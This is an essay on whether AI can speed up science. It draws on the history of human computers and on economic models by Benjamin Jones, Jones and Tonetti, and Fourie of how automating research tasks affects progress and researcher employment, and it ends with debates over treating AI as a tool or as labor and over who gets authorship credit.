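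Several stayed in programming. Betty Snyder, later Holberton, wrote the first major routine for automatic programming and worked on the languages COBOL and FORTRAN. Klara von Neumann programmed some of the largest calculations at Los Alamos in the 1950s. At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan, who had run a computing group of black women, learned FORTRAN and became a programmer. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the Mathematical Tables Project became the basis of the Institute for Numerical Analysis at UCLA. The Mathematical Association of America also traces to the project the groups that built two early electronic computers, SEAC and SWAC.

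These careers are better documented than those of the other computers and were probably not typical. Many women left computing just after the war, before electronic machines could have replaced them. The government cancelled most of its wartime research, and employers gave many of the remaining jobs to men returning from military service. The main alternatives for women with mathematical training were teaching and office work in insurance and other businesses, and official publicity encouraged women to go home. Light follows individual women and doesn't estimate how many of the 200 became programmers, so the case shows that an occupation disappeared but not how well its members recovered.

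Scientists and engineers had no such trouble because US research effort kept growing, according to figures from Bloom and colleagues. In 1956, when machines were taking over calculation, the US Department of Labor reported a shortage of women mathematicians and statisticians and listed programming among the careers open to them. Goldstine later said that once engineers could build the hardware, programming became the bottleneck.

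### What cheap calculation did for science

If calculation had been the main limit on science, removing that limit should have led to a burst of discoveries. Computers let scientists solve problems that nobody could have solved by hand, but the evidence that they also raised the overall rate of discovery is much weaker.

Weather forecasting gained as much as any field. During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast for a small part of central Europe. He later estimated that keeping up with the weather around the globe would take 64,000 human computers. In 1950, a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used ENIAC to make 24-hour forecasts for North America, and each forecast took about 24 hours to produce. Sweden and the United States were issuing computer forecasts routinely by the mid-1950s.

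But arithmetic was only part of Richardson's problem. His forecast predicted a huge rise in air pressure on a day when the pressure barely changed, because small imbalances in his starting data had produced large false waves. A faster computer would have given him the same wrong answer sooner. Charney's team succeeded partly because Charney had found simpler equations that left those waves out, and because weather balloons now measured the upper air. Since then, useful forecasts have reached about one day further ahead each decade. They gained roughly two days between the 1980s and the early 2000s, while calculation became more than 300,000 times cheaper by Nordhaus's figures.

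The story is similar in X-ray crystallography, where scientists work out the positions of atoms in a molecule from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. In the 1950s, Dorothy Hodgkin's group at Oxford determined the structure of vitamin B12 with the help of calculations on SWAC, and John Kendrew's group at Cambridge used the EDSAC computer for myoglobin, the first protein structure to be solved. Doing the calculations for a protein by hand would have been hopeless, but solving protein structures also required a new method. A detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and the structure depends on both. Max Perutz, who worked alongside Kendrew, had started on the larger protein hemoglobin in 1937 and was stuck on this problem for some sixteen years, until he showed in 1953 that attaching heavy atoms to the protein could supply the missing information.

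Machines have taken over two kinds of routine work in particle physics. From the 1940s, laboratories hired women, known as "scanner girls", to search photographs for particle tracks. Electronic detectors and software now do this, and computers also do most of the theoretical calculations. *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains why even perfect calculation would not replace experiments. Physicists predict the results of collisions so that they can compare the predictions with what happens, and a disagreement may mean that they need a new theory. So a faster prediction is of little use until there is a measurement to compare it with.

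The main discoveries in particle physics did not come faster over time. Between 1974 and 1983, physicists found the charm and bottom quarks, the tau lepton, the gluon, and the W and Z bosons. In the more than forty years since, they have found three more particles of the standard theory: the top quark in 1995, the tau neutrino in 2000 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Theorists had predicted the Higgs in 1964, but finding it took a much more powerful collider. This count is a crude measure, since the theory contains a limited number of particles and the last ones were the hardest to produce. Computers were also essential to the later discoveries, because nobody could have found the Higgs in the collider's data by hand. Particle physics might have slowed down much more without computers.

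Physicists did not run out of work either. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) used particle physics as her example in a comment on a paper by Benjamin Jones, also an economist. Jones (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that Hall found computing had transformed key tasks in the field while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. One reason is that new tools create new tasks for people.

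OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives examples of such tasks. Particle physicists had to develop new ways of managing and sharing huge amounts of data. They also check major results with separate detectors that work on different principles and belong to different international teams. In biology, automated DNA sequencing created demand for new skills and a new discipline, bioinformatics. Neither example shows how the fraction of the work that people do has changed since 1950, and Hall's point is also an observation about the field, not a measurement.

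Benjamin Jones gives an example from economics. Economists often use regression to estimate how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, and solving a regression involves inverting a matrix. Jones writes that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him his entire lifetime, while his computer does it in about a minute. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he says a regression with a million observations takes a few seconds.

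A rough calculation supports the claim about a lifetime. With a million observations and two explanatory factors, building the matrix and the rest of the equations takes about five million multiplications. At 80 seconds each, they would take one person 111,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work. The 450 people of the Mathematical Tables Project could have done them in about six weeks. Before electronic computers, only a government or another very rich employer could run a large regression, whereas any student can run one now.

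Yet Benjamin Jones says economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since statistical software arrived, though he admits it's hard to know how to measure this. His explanation is that economists still struggle to find the right theory and a convincing way to test it, and faster regressions help only a little with either. A task central to the field became millions of times faster, and if that alone could speed up economics tenfold, the change should be hard to miss. Progress may still have sped up in ways that are harder to see, for example because economists now discard wrong ideas sooner.

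### A substitute in one task

Electronic computers completely replaced human computers in a research task that had employed hundreds of people in a single office. The simplest version of the reply, that past tools complemented people and AI will be the first to replace them, is therefore wrong. Electronic computers also made physicists, meteorologists and economists more productive, and these professions grew. The same machine can be a substitute for some workers and a complement to others.

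The elasticity of substitution (σ) between electronic and human computers was very high, so once machines were cheap enough, employers had little reason to hire people for calculation. But σ between calculation and the rest of research was low, because more arithmetic could not make up for a missing theory or measurement. Machines can therefore replace people entirely in some tasks even if the average σ for research as a whole is below 1, as Growiec and colleagues estimate.

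Calculation also met the reply's other premises. Human computers were in limited supply during the war, when Goldstine's project ran out of civilian women to recruit. Machines then did the same work, and anyone with enough money could buy more of them. The supply of this kind of research labor stopped depending on the number of people and grew to trillions of times what human computers could have provided. If meeting the four premises in a single task were enough to speed up science, science should have sped up after 1950. The reply therefore depends on AI taking over a much larger part of research, as Davidson conceded when he considered the end of hand calculation.

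This supports the sceptic, since spectacular performance at one task is weak evidence that research as a whole will accelerate. But the outcome also depended on people having other work to move to. Electronic computers created the job of programming, and people got it because no machine could do it. The same was true of the new tasks in particle physics and biology. An AI system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would compete for such work from the start, unlike the electronic computers of the 1950s.

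## How automating single tasks can raise the need for researchers

Electronic computers took over scientific calculation from people, then kept getting faster and cheaper at it for decades. Benjamin Jones, the economist who observed that fast regressions had not transformed economics, models these two changes separately. In his model, both speed up research, but they have opposite effects on the share of a laboratory's budget spent on people.

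### Better machines and newly automated tasks

Like Aghion and colleagues, Benjamin Jones divides research into tasks that are all needed, such as defining a question, collecting data and writing up the results, and sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them below 1. People can do every task, and machines can do some. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if that yields more work per dollar, and it divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

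In this model, machine productivity is how well machines do the tasks they already perform, and the automation share is the fraction of research tasks they perform. A sharper telescope or a faster chip raises machine productivity, and the sceptic who calls AI a better tool has this kind of change in mind. The automation share rises when a machine starts doing a task that used to need a researcher, which is the added labor described in the reply to the sceptic. Falling prices count as higher machine productivity, because only work per dollar matters to the laboratory. The reply therefore depends on both changes, with AI first taking over researchers' tasks and copies of it then becoming cheap.

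Most of Jones's examples use a σ of 1/2, at which research behaves like a job done one stage at a time. Speeding up one stage can save at most the time that stage takes. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a system runs when some of its parts speed up, has the same form.

Labor makes up about two thirds of spending on research and development in rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one third. Suppose machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. In the model those tasks took a third of the time, so the work now goes 1.5 times as fast. The tasks also no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and hire 50% more of them. This makes the remaining tasks go 1.5 times as fast, so progress is 2.25 times as fast overall.

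If machines also take over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the ceiling rises to 4 times. The tasks left to people account for half of the original time, so research goes twice as fast, and each of those tasks gets twice as much human work. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 15 × 15, or 225 times.

These ceilings depend heavily on σ. The table applies Jones's formula to two other values, one lower and one close to the estimates by Growiec and colleagues. Every case assumes that machines are infinitely good at the tasks they do.

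| σ between tasks | People keep all their tasks | Machines take over 25% of them | Machines take over 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 48 times |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times |
| 0.75 | 5 times | 16 times | about 50,000 times |

In practice machines will not be infinitely good, so Jones also calculates what a tenfold speed-up would require. With σ at 1/2, machines have to take over at least about half of researchers' tasks, however good they are. If they take over 60% of the tasks, they must also become about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and if they take over 80%, only about ten times. Jones applies this result to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined in 2024. Millions of AI geniuses would not bring a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks could not be done on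 a computer.

Automation also has a limited effect if the machines don't improve. In Jones's example, machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the money. If they took over the other half and were no better at it than at their present work, progress would again be only 2.25 times as fast. If they were barely cheaper than people, full automation would speed up progress very little.

### What the laboratory does with its money

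The same calculation shows how better machines can raise the need for researchers. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks take up less of the budget, and the share spent on people rises from 67% towards 100%. Automating more tasks lowers that share, which falls from 67% to 40% if machines of unchanged quality take over half of the tasks people do.

When both changes happen together and machines become infinitely good, the whole budget goes to people as long as they have any task left, even if machines do nearly everything. There would then be as many researchers as ever, all working on the last few tasks. The laboratory stops needing people only when machines take over those tasks too.

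This depends on the laboratory being able to hire at the going wage. Jones assumes that it can, since research and development is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to hire 50% more researchers, they would run out of trained candidates, and wages would rise instead of employment. If the number of researchers is fixed, the ceilings for σ = 1/2 fall from 2.25, 4 and 225 to 1.5, 2.7 and 150.

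The one-third share for machines also overstates the share of research AI could do, because it includes buildings, materials and particle accelerators. If AI can do only half of this non-human work, infinitely good AI makes research just 44% faster. The model holds the research budget fixed, though, so it leaves out the extra research that society can fund as faster progress makes it richer. Jones's figures describe the initial gain in progress per dollar, which shrinks over time if ideas get harder to find.

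Speeding up the economy would require faster research in most fields, because slow-moving industries slow the others down. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. He adds that a tenfold speed-up is a very demanding standard. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### The evidence that tasks limit one another

Jones takes his σ of 1/2 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on team and individual impact in science and invention. They fitted a formula of this kind to hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that σ was below 1 in every field and about 1/2 in the median field.

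Ahmadpoor and Jones's evidence is broad, but it only shows how results vary with who is on a team. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, though they may not. Colleagues differ far less from one another than a modern computer differs from one built in 1970, so the study covers a narrow range of the improvements that matter here. A weak colleague can also spoil a paper through mistakes, whereas a slow machine mostly delays it.

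Jones offers two informal tests as further support: whether a single mistake can ruin the whole result, as it can in rocket design, and whether progress speeds up sharply when one important task improves enormously. Besides regressions, he cites AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It radically improved one part of drug design, but he thinks it has not by itself made the whole process much faster. These are judgments about whole fields, and nobody has measured how fast the fields would have moved without these improvements.

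If σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole, computing should take a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) use national accounts to show that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though people use far more computing.

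This fits a σ below 1, though it covers all uses of computers, not just research. As machines improve, their falling price pushes the share down, while newly automated tasks push it up. So far the falling price has had the larger effect. A large and lasting rise in the share would suggest that AI was taking over tasks faster than its price was falling.

The automation share in research is harder to measure. Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks that break a project into parts. One such benchmark, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21% of them. If that were the automation share of a whole field, Jones's formula would give a ceiling of 3.6 times. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the number is only an illustration. He also warns that an average score can mislead. An AI system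 that does nine of ten tasks perfectly and fails the tenth scores 90%, but the project fails unless a person does the tenth.

### What freezing automation would have cost

Economists call such a task a weak link, meaning that everything else depends on it and it limits total output. The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring and made it brittle. According to a passage by Charles Jones in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development.

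Jones and Tonetti use weak links to explain the growth of the US economy since 1950. They again divide production into tasks that either a person or a machine can do, and they set σ between tasks at 0.3. Most of their data come from official statistics on output, inputs and incomes. But no statistics record which tasks machines perform, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and judge when machines had taken over each one. By these answers, the automation share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

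In the model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti note that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

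They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but output would have been limited by the people doing the other two thirds.

This result supports the reply's claim that a better tool and a newly automated task are very different. But it also means that machines were taking over people's work across the whole economy, not only in calculation, while growth stayed steady.

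The 87% estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, which means productivity would have declined. The estimates from ChatGPT matter even more. If tasks were automated only half as fast as those estimates imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that freezing automation would have reduced growth much. In a January 2026 draft, where freezing automation removed essentially all growth, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The March version is still preliminary.

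### Two simulations of the future

Weak links also make the immediate gains from AI look small. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 1/2, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid work. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by only about 19% under their formula.

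These are one-time gains, and they leave out AI's effect on research. Jones and Tonetti include it by simulating an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more research.

The simulation uses two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

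Even in the fast version, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still do some of the tasks until near the end. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, the explosion never happens, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slow version, whether machines will eventually do everything makes no visible difference for 75 years.

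The most direct published objection is that automation happens too slowly in these simulations. In a July 2026 post on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey argues that AI broke the historical trend about a decade ago, when single-task systems began to give way to systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth reaches 13% in the fastest case in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, which use newer figures than the March paper.

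McCluskey accepts that weak links exist but thinks that few of them will be human after 2030. If AI and robots can do every task that growth requires, energy or materials will limit growth instead of people, even if σ between tasks is low. His main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and he assumes that physical work will follow. His case is weaker for robots. Charles Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a robot car race in 2005 showed their promise. However, Jones and Tonetti's estimates show automation speeding up substantially in the software industry, where one would expect AI's influence to appear first.

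Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model includes nothing specific to AI, such as "digital workers" whose number grows with investment in AI, or a separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Adding digital workers might change less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would speed up growth mainly by automating the remaining tasks sooner.

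Coey's point about incentives is harder to answer. In the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, with no extra effort going to the tasks that hold everything back. But these weak links are scarce and therefore expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to automate them first. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

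### Why research teams may grow before they shrink

Weak links also help explain why automation often doesn't reduce employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Charles Jones attributes this to the fact that reading scans is only one part of the job. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages by making the remaining work more valuable, but automating all of them lowers wages.

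In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, works out when demand for researchers would stop rising and start falling. He imagines a laboratory where one leader supplies judgment and a team carries out the work. AI does some of the team's tasks for less money. Research becomes cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but people do a smaller share. Whether the team grows or shrinks depends on which effect is stronger.

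In Fourie's formula, the team is largest when the share of its tasks done by AI reaches

(β − r) ÷ (β × (1 − r))

Here r is the cost of an AI task relative to the same task done by a person, and β measures how strongly the laboratory's output responds to more work by the team. With his central values of r = 0.1 and β = 0.6, the peak comes at about 93%. The table shows what his model implies for a team that starts with ten members.

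| Share of the team's tasks done by AI | Total work carried out | Team members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 times as much | 22 |
| 80% | 24 times | 48 |
| 93% | 93 times | 65 |
| 99% | 255 times | 25 |
| 100% | 316 times | 0 |

The team grows more than sixfold while AI takes over nearly all of its original work, then shrinks to nothing as AI takes over the last few percent. So the number of researchers can rise even while AI does most of what researchers used to do. In Narayanan's example of software engineering, employment also grew enormously as tools improved. That history shows that demand can grow faster than automation for decades, but not what happens once automation is almost complete.

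The growth in the table is so large because Fourie assumes that a laboratory can always get money to expand when additional research is worth more than it costs. But many laboratories have fixed grants. If the budget for the team's work stayed the same, his cost formula implies that the team would shrink from the start, from ten people to nine at 50% automation and five at 90%. In Benjamin Jones's model, spending on people can rise even with a fixed budget, but only because machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. Fourie's model doesn't include this effect, since it holds the price of an AI task constant.

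Fourie draws β and r at random from ranges he considers plausible but did not estimate from data. The median peak is at 91%, and 90% of the results fall between 75% and 97%. Some combinations produce no peak. If AI costs too much, the team never grows, and if people must always do more than about 7% of the work (at the central values), the team grows to a stable size. A falling AI price would move the peak later and make it less likely in fields that always need some human work.

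Fourie also assumes that a human always supplies the leader's judgment. This excludes the possibility most important to the reply, that an AI system could also choose the questions and evaluate the answers. And if young researchers learn judgment by doing the team's work, as he suggests they may, automating that work could eventually leave fewer people able to lead.

Fourie scores how much physical work the papers in 30 fields involve to identify the fields most likely to reach a peak. Theoretical computer science and algebra and number theory come first because their papers involve no physical work. For teams whose work AI could do entirely, he estimates that the peak will come in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, and in mid-2028 with realistic delays. Both dates assume that progress on software tasks carries over to research. If adoption levels off between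 80% and 100% of such tasks, only half of his simulations have a peak.

So far the data neither support nor contradict the model. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints, papers posted before formal publication, and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors by the end of 2025. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used AI agents that write code, and most of the increase in use had come since late December. Since researchers form their teams well before a paper appears, Fourie expected no visible change before the second half of 2026.

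## Whether tool and labor can be told apart

Benjamin Jones and Fourie both need to know how many research tasks machines have taken over. Counting those tasks requires deciding whether a machine is doing a task or only helping the person who does it. This is hard to decide even for an ordinary computer, and the question puzzled growth economists long before AI systems could do research.

### A better computer or a longer day

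Suppose a firm replaces its computers with new ones that are twice as good. In effect, the firm may now have twice as many of its old computers, or its workers may have more time because they finish their work sooner. Jones and Tonetti point out that the usual formula for output gives no way to decide between these interpretations. In that formula, output depends on the number of machines multiplied by their productivity, B, and on the number of workers multiplied by theirs, A. A better computer has to raise either A or B. Many economists have chosen B and estimated its growth from the falling price of computers, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that this is right.

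Their task model avoids the choice. For each task,

output = machines × machine productivity + workers × worker productivity

Because the two terms are added together, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task. A better computer raises machine productivity in the tasks computers already do, without making people better at their own tasks. Workers' wages may still rise, since the tasks depend on one another and faster computing makes human work more valuable.

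Economy-wide totals can hide this. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, B fell by 1.0% a year while A rose by 2.3%. Taken literally, these figures mean that machines became less productive over seven decades while people became much more productive. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to automation. When machines take over tasks, firms spread their machines across more tasks, which lowers B, and workers concentrate on fewer, which raises A. So a period in which machines replaced people can look like one in which people became more productive. Figures on AI in research could easily be misread in the same way.

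Benjamin Jones puts AI in one category, "machines", with microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. He describes telescopes and thermometers as doing a human task, observation, better than the senses can. Written as a formula, his cost condition for giving a task to a machine is that

(machine productivity × wage) ÷ (human productivity × machine cost) is at least 1

An AI system that works half as fast as a researcher but costs a twentieth as much per hour does ten times as much work per dollar, so the laboratory uses it. In a footnote, Jones suggests that one could think of machines as available for every task but useless at many of them. On that view, a microscope and an AI system differ only in how many tasks they do well and cheaply enough.

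This is a sensible way to plan a budget, but it can hide the need for people. A microscope magnifies, but somebody still has to look through it. Counting "observation" as a single task done by the microscope leaves that person out. A second microscope doesn't double the laboratory's observations unless there is a second person to use it.

### Five criteria and four cases

Everyday language doesn't help much. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe AI as a spectrum of "computer tools" for cognitive tasks, including many that only people used to do. That makes AI a tool by name and labor by function. At least five criteria could give a firmer answer. A machine might count as research labor if

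1. it does a task that a researcher used to do;
2. it can replace researchers, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1;
3. its numbers can grow without anyone training more people;
4. it chooses its own next steps;
5. it can finish a project with no human input.

The table applies them to a pocket calculator, the protein program AlphaFold, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs) and a system that produces complete mathematical proofs.

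| Criterion | Calculator | AlphaFold | Coding agent | Proof system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a researcher's former task | Yes | Yes, by a different method | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces researchers (σ above 1) | In arithmetic | For structures it predicts well | In much programming | In finding some proofs |
| Multiplies without trained people | No, each needs a user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses its next steps | No | No | Yes, within an assignment | Yes, within a problem |
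| Finishes a project alone | No | No | Sometimes, if the project is a program | Nearly, if the project is one proof |

A calculator does the arithmetic that human computers once did, but someone has to type in every number. So one person with a hundred calculators gets no more done than with one.

AlphaFold is harder to classify. It predicts a protein's shape, which biologists used to find by experiment. Jones and Tonetti would treat this as a new procedure for an old task. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. AlphaFold also needs little attention while it runs, but it covers only part of a project. To design a cancer drug, as Benjamin Jones describes it, researchers identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts the protein without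 serious side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Even the protein's function depends on more than its shape, because it is also affected by chemical changes after the cell builds the protein.

A coding agent differs from both because it can run a program, read the error message and decide what to try next. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, distinguish this ability from running unattended. A thermostat on a schedule runs unattended, but it doesn't work out how to reach a goal. They classify current research agents as partially autonomous assistants, one stage below independent researchers. They add that some systems could probably work with nearly full autonomy if people allowed it, though with significant limitations. How independent a system looks therefore depends partly on what people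 allow it to do.

The proof system comes closest to meeting all five criteria. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems. An internal version of the company's Astra model generated the arguments. Finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total for computing, at OpenAI's prices for a comparable model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI was testing the model on open problems, so the model didn't have to decide which parts of mathematics were worth working on.

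### Where the criteria disagree

Doing a task that researchers used to do isn't enough to make a machine labor, because a calculator does that too. Requiring it to finish a project with no human input would be too strict, since many human researchers would fail that test. Doctoral students often get their topics from a supervisor, and experimental scientists depend on technicians. It also isn't enough that a machine can be copied without trained people. Anyone can copy a spreadsheet program, but its users still have to decide what to calculate.

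The ability to choose the next step has indirect economic importance, even though it seems central to research. AlphaFold saves people work without choosing what to do next, while an agent that plans its own work badly may save them none. The ability matters because it frees the time someone would otherwise spend directing the system, provided the system's choices are good.

The remaining measure, σ, is closest to what growth models need, but it isn't a fixed property of a machine. It can be very high within a task and low between tasks, as it was with the human computers. If firms can also hand more tasks to machines, the elasticity between machines and workers as a whole is higher than the one between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates for machines and workers of about 0.3 to 0.7. Like Growiec and colleagues' estimate for research, these may be too low for a machine that can take over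 many more tasks.

### One task, one project, one field

The answer also depends on how much of the work is considered. Benjamin Jones describes an economics project that uses US government records. The researchers choose a question and a method, get the Census Bureau's approval, gain access to a secure data center, learn how the data are organized, write the code, assess the results, and complete a disclosure process. If a coding agent writes all the code, it has done one of seven steps. If the coding is instead counted as four steps (cleaning the data, running the main analysis, checking it, and drawing the charts), the agent has done four of ten.

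Working time is a better basis for comparison, because splitting a step doesn't change how long it takes. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the researchers' time on such a project. The agent then replaces all the human work in programming and 30% of the human work in the project. In a field where only half the projects need code, it replaces 15%, assuming all projects take equally long. So one economist can correctly call the agent a substitute for researchers and another can correctly call it a tool, depending on which of these levels they measure.

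How much productivity growth is credited to automation also depends on the period considered. Automation contributed nothing if only the switch from worker to machine counts, but most of the growth if the machine's later improvement counts too. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much economic growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, and nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

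### Ownership and economic function

A sceptic could object that none of this is necessary, because AI is plainly capital. Companies build, buy and own it, and they pay it no wages. The law also treats it as property. According to Resnik and colleagues, US authorities have refused to grant patents or copyrights to AI systems, and the courts have so far upheld those decisions.

All of this is true, but growth models use the two categories for a different purpose. Jones and Tonetti's formula for a task includes how much of the task the machine can do and at what cost, but not who owns the machine. Ownership determines who receives the income, so it matters a great deal for inequality. It matters very little for the number of discoveries, except that owners decide how much of the income to invest in more machines.

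The argument that AI can multiply research labor depends on AI being capital, because investors can turn part of today's output into more AI. Davidson modeled AI both as capital and as labor and found the two descriptions compatible.

Accounting categories match economic function poorly, and computing power is an example. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI research improves AI, and they separate computing power that runs AI researchers from computing power that runs experiments. The same chip may supply research labor in the morning, when it runs a system that plans an experiment, and serve as research equipment in the afternoon, when it runs the experiment. Its owner records it as the same asset in both cases.

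Cunningham and colleagues also offer a definition that avoids the words "tool" and "labor". Research has reached "R&D automatability" when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Because the definition is about results, an AI system may reach them by a completely different route from human researchers, as AlphaFold does. A system that matched researchers at ten times the cost wouldn't qualify. Even after research becomes automatable, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in jobs that AI could do.

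Their definition describes an end point, so it leaves unclear how to classify a system that makes a third of the improvements, or one that makes all of them under close supervision.

### Who signs the proof

A dispute among mathematicians has added to the debate the question of who deserves credit for AI's work and who is responsible for its mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI but to assign both credit and responsibility only to people. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

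AI companies have followed other rules. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit-distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had contributed. For its ten later results, OpenAI accepted responsibility for their correctness but wrote that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they came about. Anthropic goes further and lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

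Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a blog post defending the declaration, calls its position on human authorship a political statement and not a logical deduction. The post also quotes the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, whose rules require every author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. Those rules exclude Claude. They also exclude "OpenAI", because the association doesn't accept collective authors.

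Resnik and colleagues argue for keeping AI off the author list by distinguishing between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is to blame. They argue that current AI systems are like the child because they can do the research but lack the understanding and motivation that moral responsibility requires. They accept that some philosophers require less for moral responsibility.

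Their practical advice shows that responsibility and economic function can differ widely. They treat an AI agent as a tool when assigning credit, and want researchers to report it in the methods section as they would an electron microscope. But they also want researchers to supervise it as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback, which makes its role in the work something like a junior colleague's.

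Three papers could contain the same proof, found by the same system at the same cost, but one might credit a mathematician, another a company, and the third the model. Mathematics would gain equally from each, and each would have taken the same amount of human work. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, similarly argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the field's goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. The idea production function also counts discoveries regardless of who made them.

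Authorship rules can still affect how much work people do. If an AI system does nearly all of a project, perhaps nobody has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues would solve this by requiring people to contribute more, ideally from the start. Where that hasn't happened, a person could audit the data or repeat an experiment. There are good reasons for such a rule. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists causal control over the outcome among the conditions for responsibility, and someone who merely signs a finished paper has had little control over it. But the rule would require human work even where AI could do the research alone, which is one reason research that could be automated might not be.

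### Measuring how much labor AI supplies

To tell tool from labor, it helps to ask how much human work a result still needs when AI is plentiful. An input supplies research labor to the extent that adding more of it reduces the human hours needed for a result of the same quality, at no greater cost. Those hours include time spent giving instructions, correcting mistakes and checking the outcome.

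As an illustration, suppose a typical project in some field takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time. The figures below are invented.

| Plentiful input | Human hours still needed | Projects the same staff can finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 |
| Calculators | 950 | 1.05 |
| AI that does most of the programming and analysis | 400 | 2.5 |
| AI that does nearly everything | 10 | 100 |

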